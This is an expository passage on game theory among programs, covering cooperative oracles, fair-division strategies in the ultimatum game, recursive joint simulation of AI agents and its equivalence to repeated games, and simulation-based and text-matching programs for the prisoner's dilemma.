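- It does not lower the payoff of anyone whose program or payoff affects hers, even indirectly.
- It does not change the payoff of anyone whom her program or payoff doesn't affect.

Although the jailer depends on the prisoners, they don't depend on him, so his loss doesn't block the improvement. The last condition stops an improvement in one game from disturbing an unrelated game that uses the same oracle.

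Every self-contained game with finitely many players has an oracle that leaves no such improvement. For endless chains of players, each depending on the next, the condition must be weakened slightly to allow limits of such oracles. If the players' probabilities also vary continuously with one another's, each of the best consistent outcomes comes from some cooperative oracle.

When the agents are causal maximisers, the consistent outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. A cooperative oracle then makes the two hunters choose the equilibrium in which both hunt stag, but the two prisoners still confess. The prisoners can both stay silent only if they run other programs, such as the matching program, which has weaknesses. If its opponent stays silent with a probability 0.01 lower than its own, the only consistent outcome is mutual confession. It also stays silent against an opponent who always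 does, although it would do better by confessing.

A program can discourage unfair offers while still accepting some of them. In the ultimatum game with ten coins, suppose the responder regards five each as fair and rejects an offer of four with probability 1/6. A proposer who offers four then expects 5/6 of six coins, which is no more than the five from a fair offer. Rejecting four coins is not a best response once the offer has arrived, so these strategies are not subgame perfect. The responder also needs a prior idea of a fair division, and responders with different ideas will make different demands. It remains open which programs would work best with a cooperative oracle.

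### Simulations inside simulations

Prisoners who reason causally can reach mutual silence if we change their situation instead. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider AI agents that a device can simulate because it has their source code. Suppose the device shows two prisoners a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma, and then they play it for real. If the simulated prisoners see no simulation, both real prisoners still confess. They know that they are real because they have just watched a simulation, and they know that nothing they do now will influence the other prisoner.

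The outcome can change if the simulated prisoners also watch a simulation before acting, and so do the prisoners inside that simulation. To keep the chain finite, each attempt to start a simulation fails with probability 0.01. The innermost pair sees nothing and acts first. The next pair watches the innermost pair and then acts, and this continues outwards until the real prisoners have seen every simulation. Only the real prisoners' actions determine the payoffs, and the simulated prisoners care only about those payoffs.

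A prisoner who has watched 30 nested simulations can't tell whether he is real or part of a thirty-first. Suppose everyone confesses if they have seen a confession in any simulation they watched, and otherwise stays silent. If he confesses, there is a 1 per cent chance that he is real and gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise the next pair sees his confession, everyone outside confesses, and the real payoff is 0.375. Confessing is therefore worth about 0.38, compared with 0.875 for staying silent. The strategy works as long as the chance of refusal is at most 0.8.

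This is the same calculation as for grim-trigger strategies in a repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are strategically equivalent. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the probability that another layer surrounds the current one corresponds to the discount factor. A refusal probability of 0.01 corresponds to counting each round 0.99 times as much as the one before, and the limit of 0.8 on the refusal probability corresponds to the minimum discount factor of 0.2 that we found for the repeated game.

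Because of this equivalence, the folk theorems also apply to agents who simulate each other. These theorems show that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game if the players are patient enough. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, one prisoner might have to stay silent while the other confesses. If that prisoner refuses, the punishment is mutual confession.

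Each prisoner in this arrangement considers only what his action causes, not what else it might be evidence of. If he is in a simulation, his action influences what the real prisoners see and do. Mutual silence is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an enlarged game that includes the simulations, though not of the original game. The argument requires that the prisoners cannot distinguish the simulations from reality.

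Players can also enlarge the game by letting programs act for them. Kovarik and colleagues compare their device with a program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. The program stays silent with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opposing program and copies its action. The chance of stopping at each level prevents the endless simulation that made the programs described at the start fail. Two programs of this type always stay silent when they play each other, but such programs support fewer cooperative outcomes than the joint device.

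An older solution uses a program like Rubinstein's, which stays silent if the opponent's text is identical to its own and confesses otherwise. The players are now the people who submit the programs. If both submit this one, neither can gain by switching, because the opponent's program would confess against any other program. But they have to agree on the exact text beforehand, since even an extra instruction that does nothing, added to one program, would make both confess.
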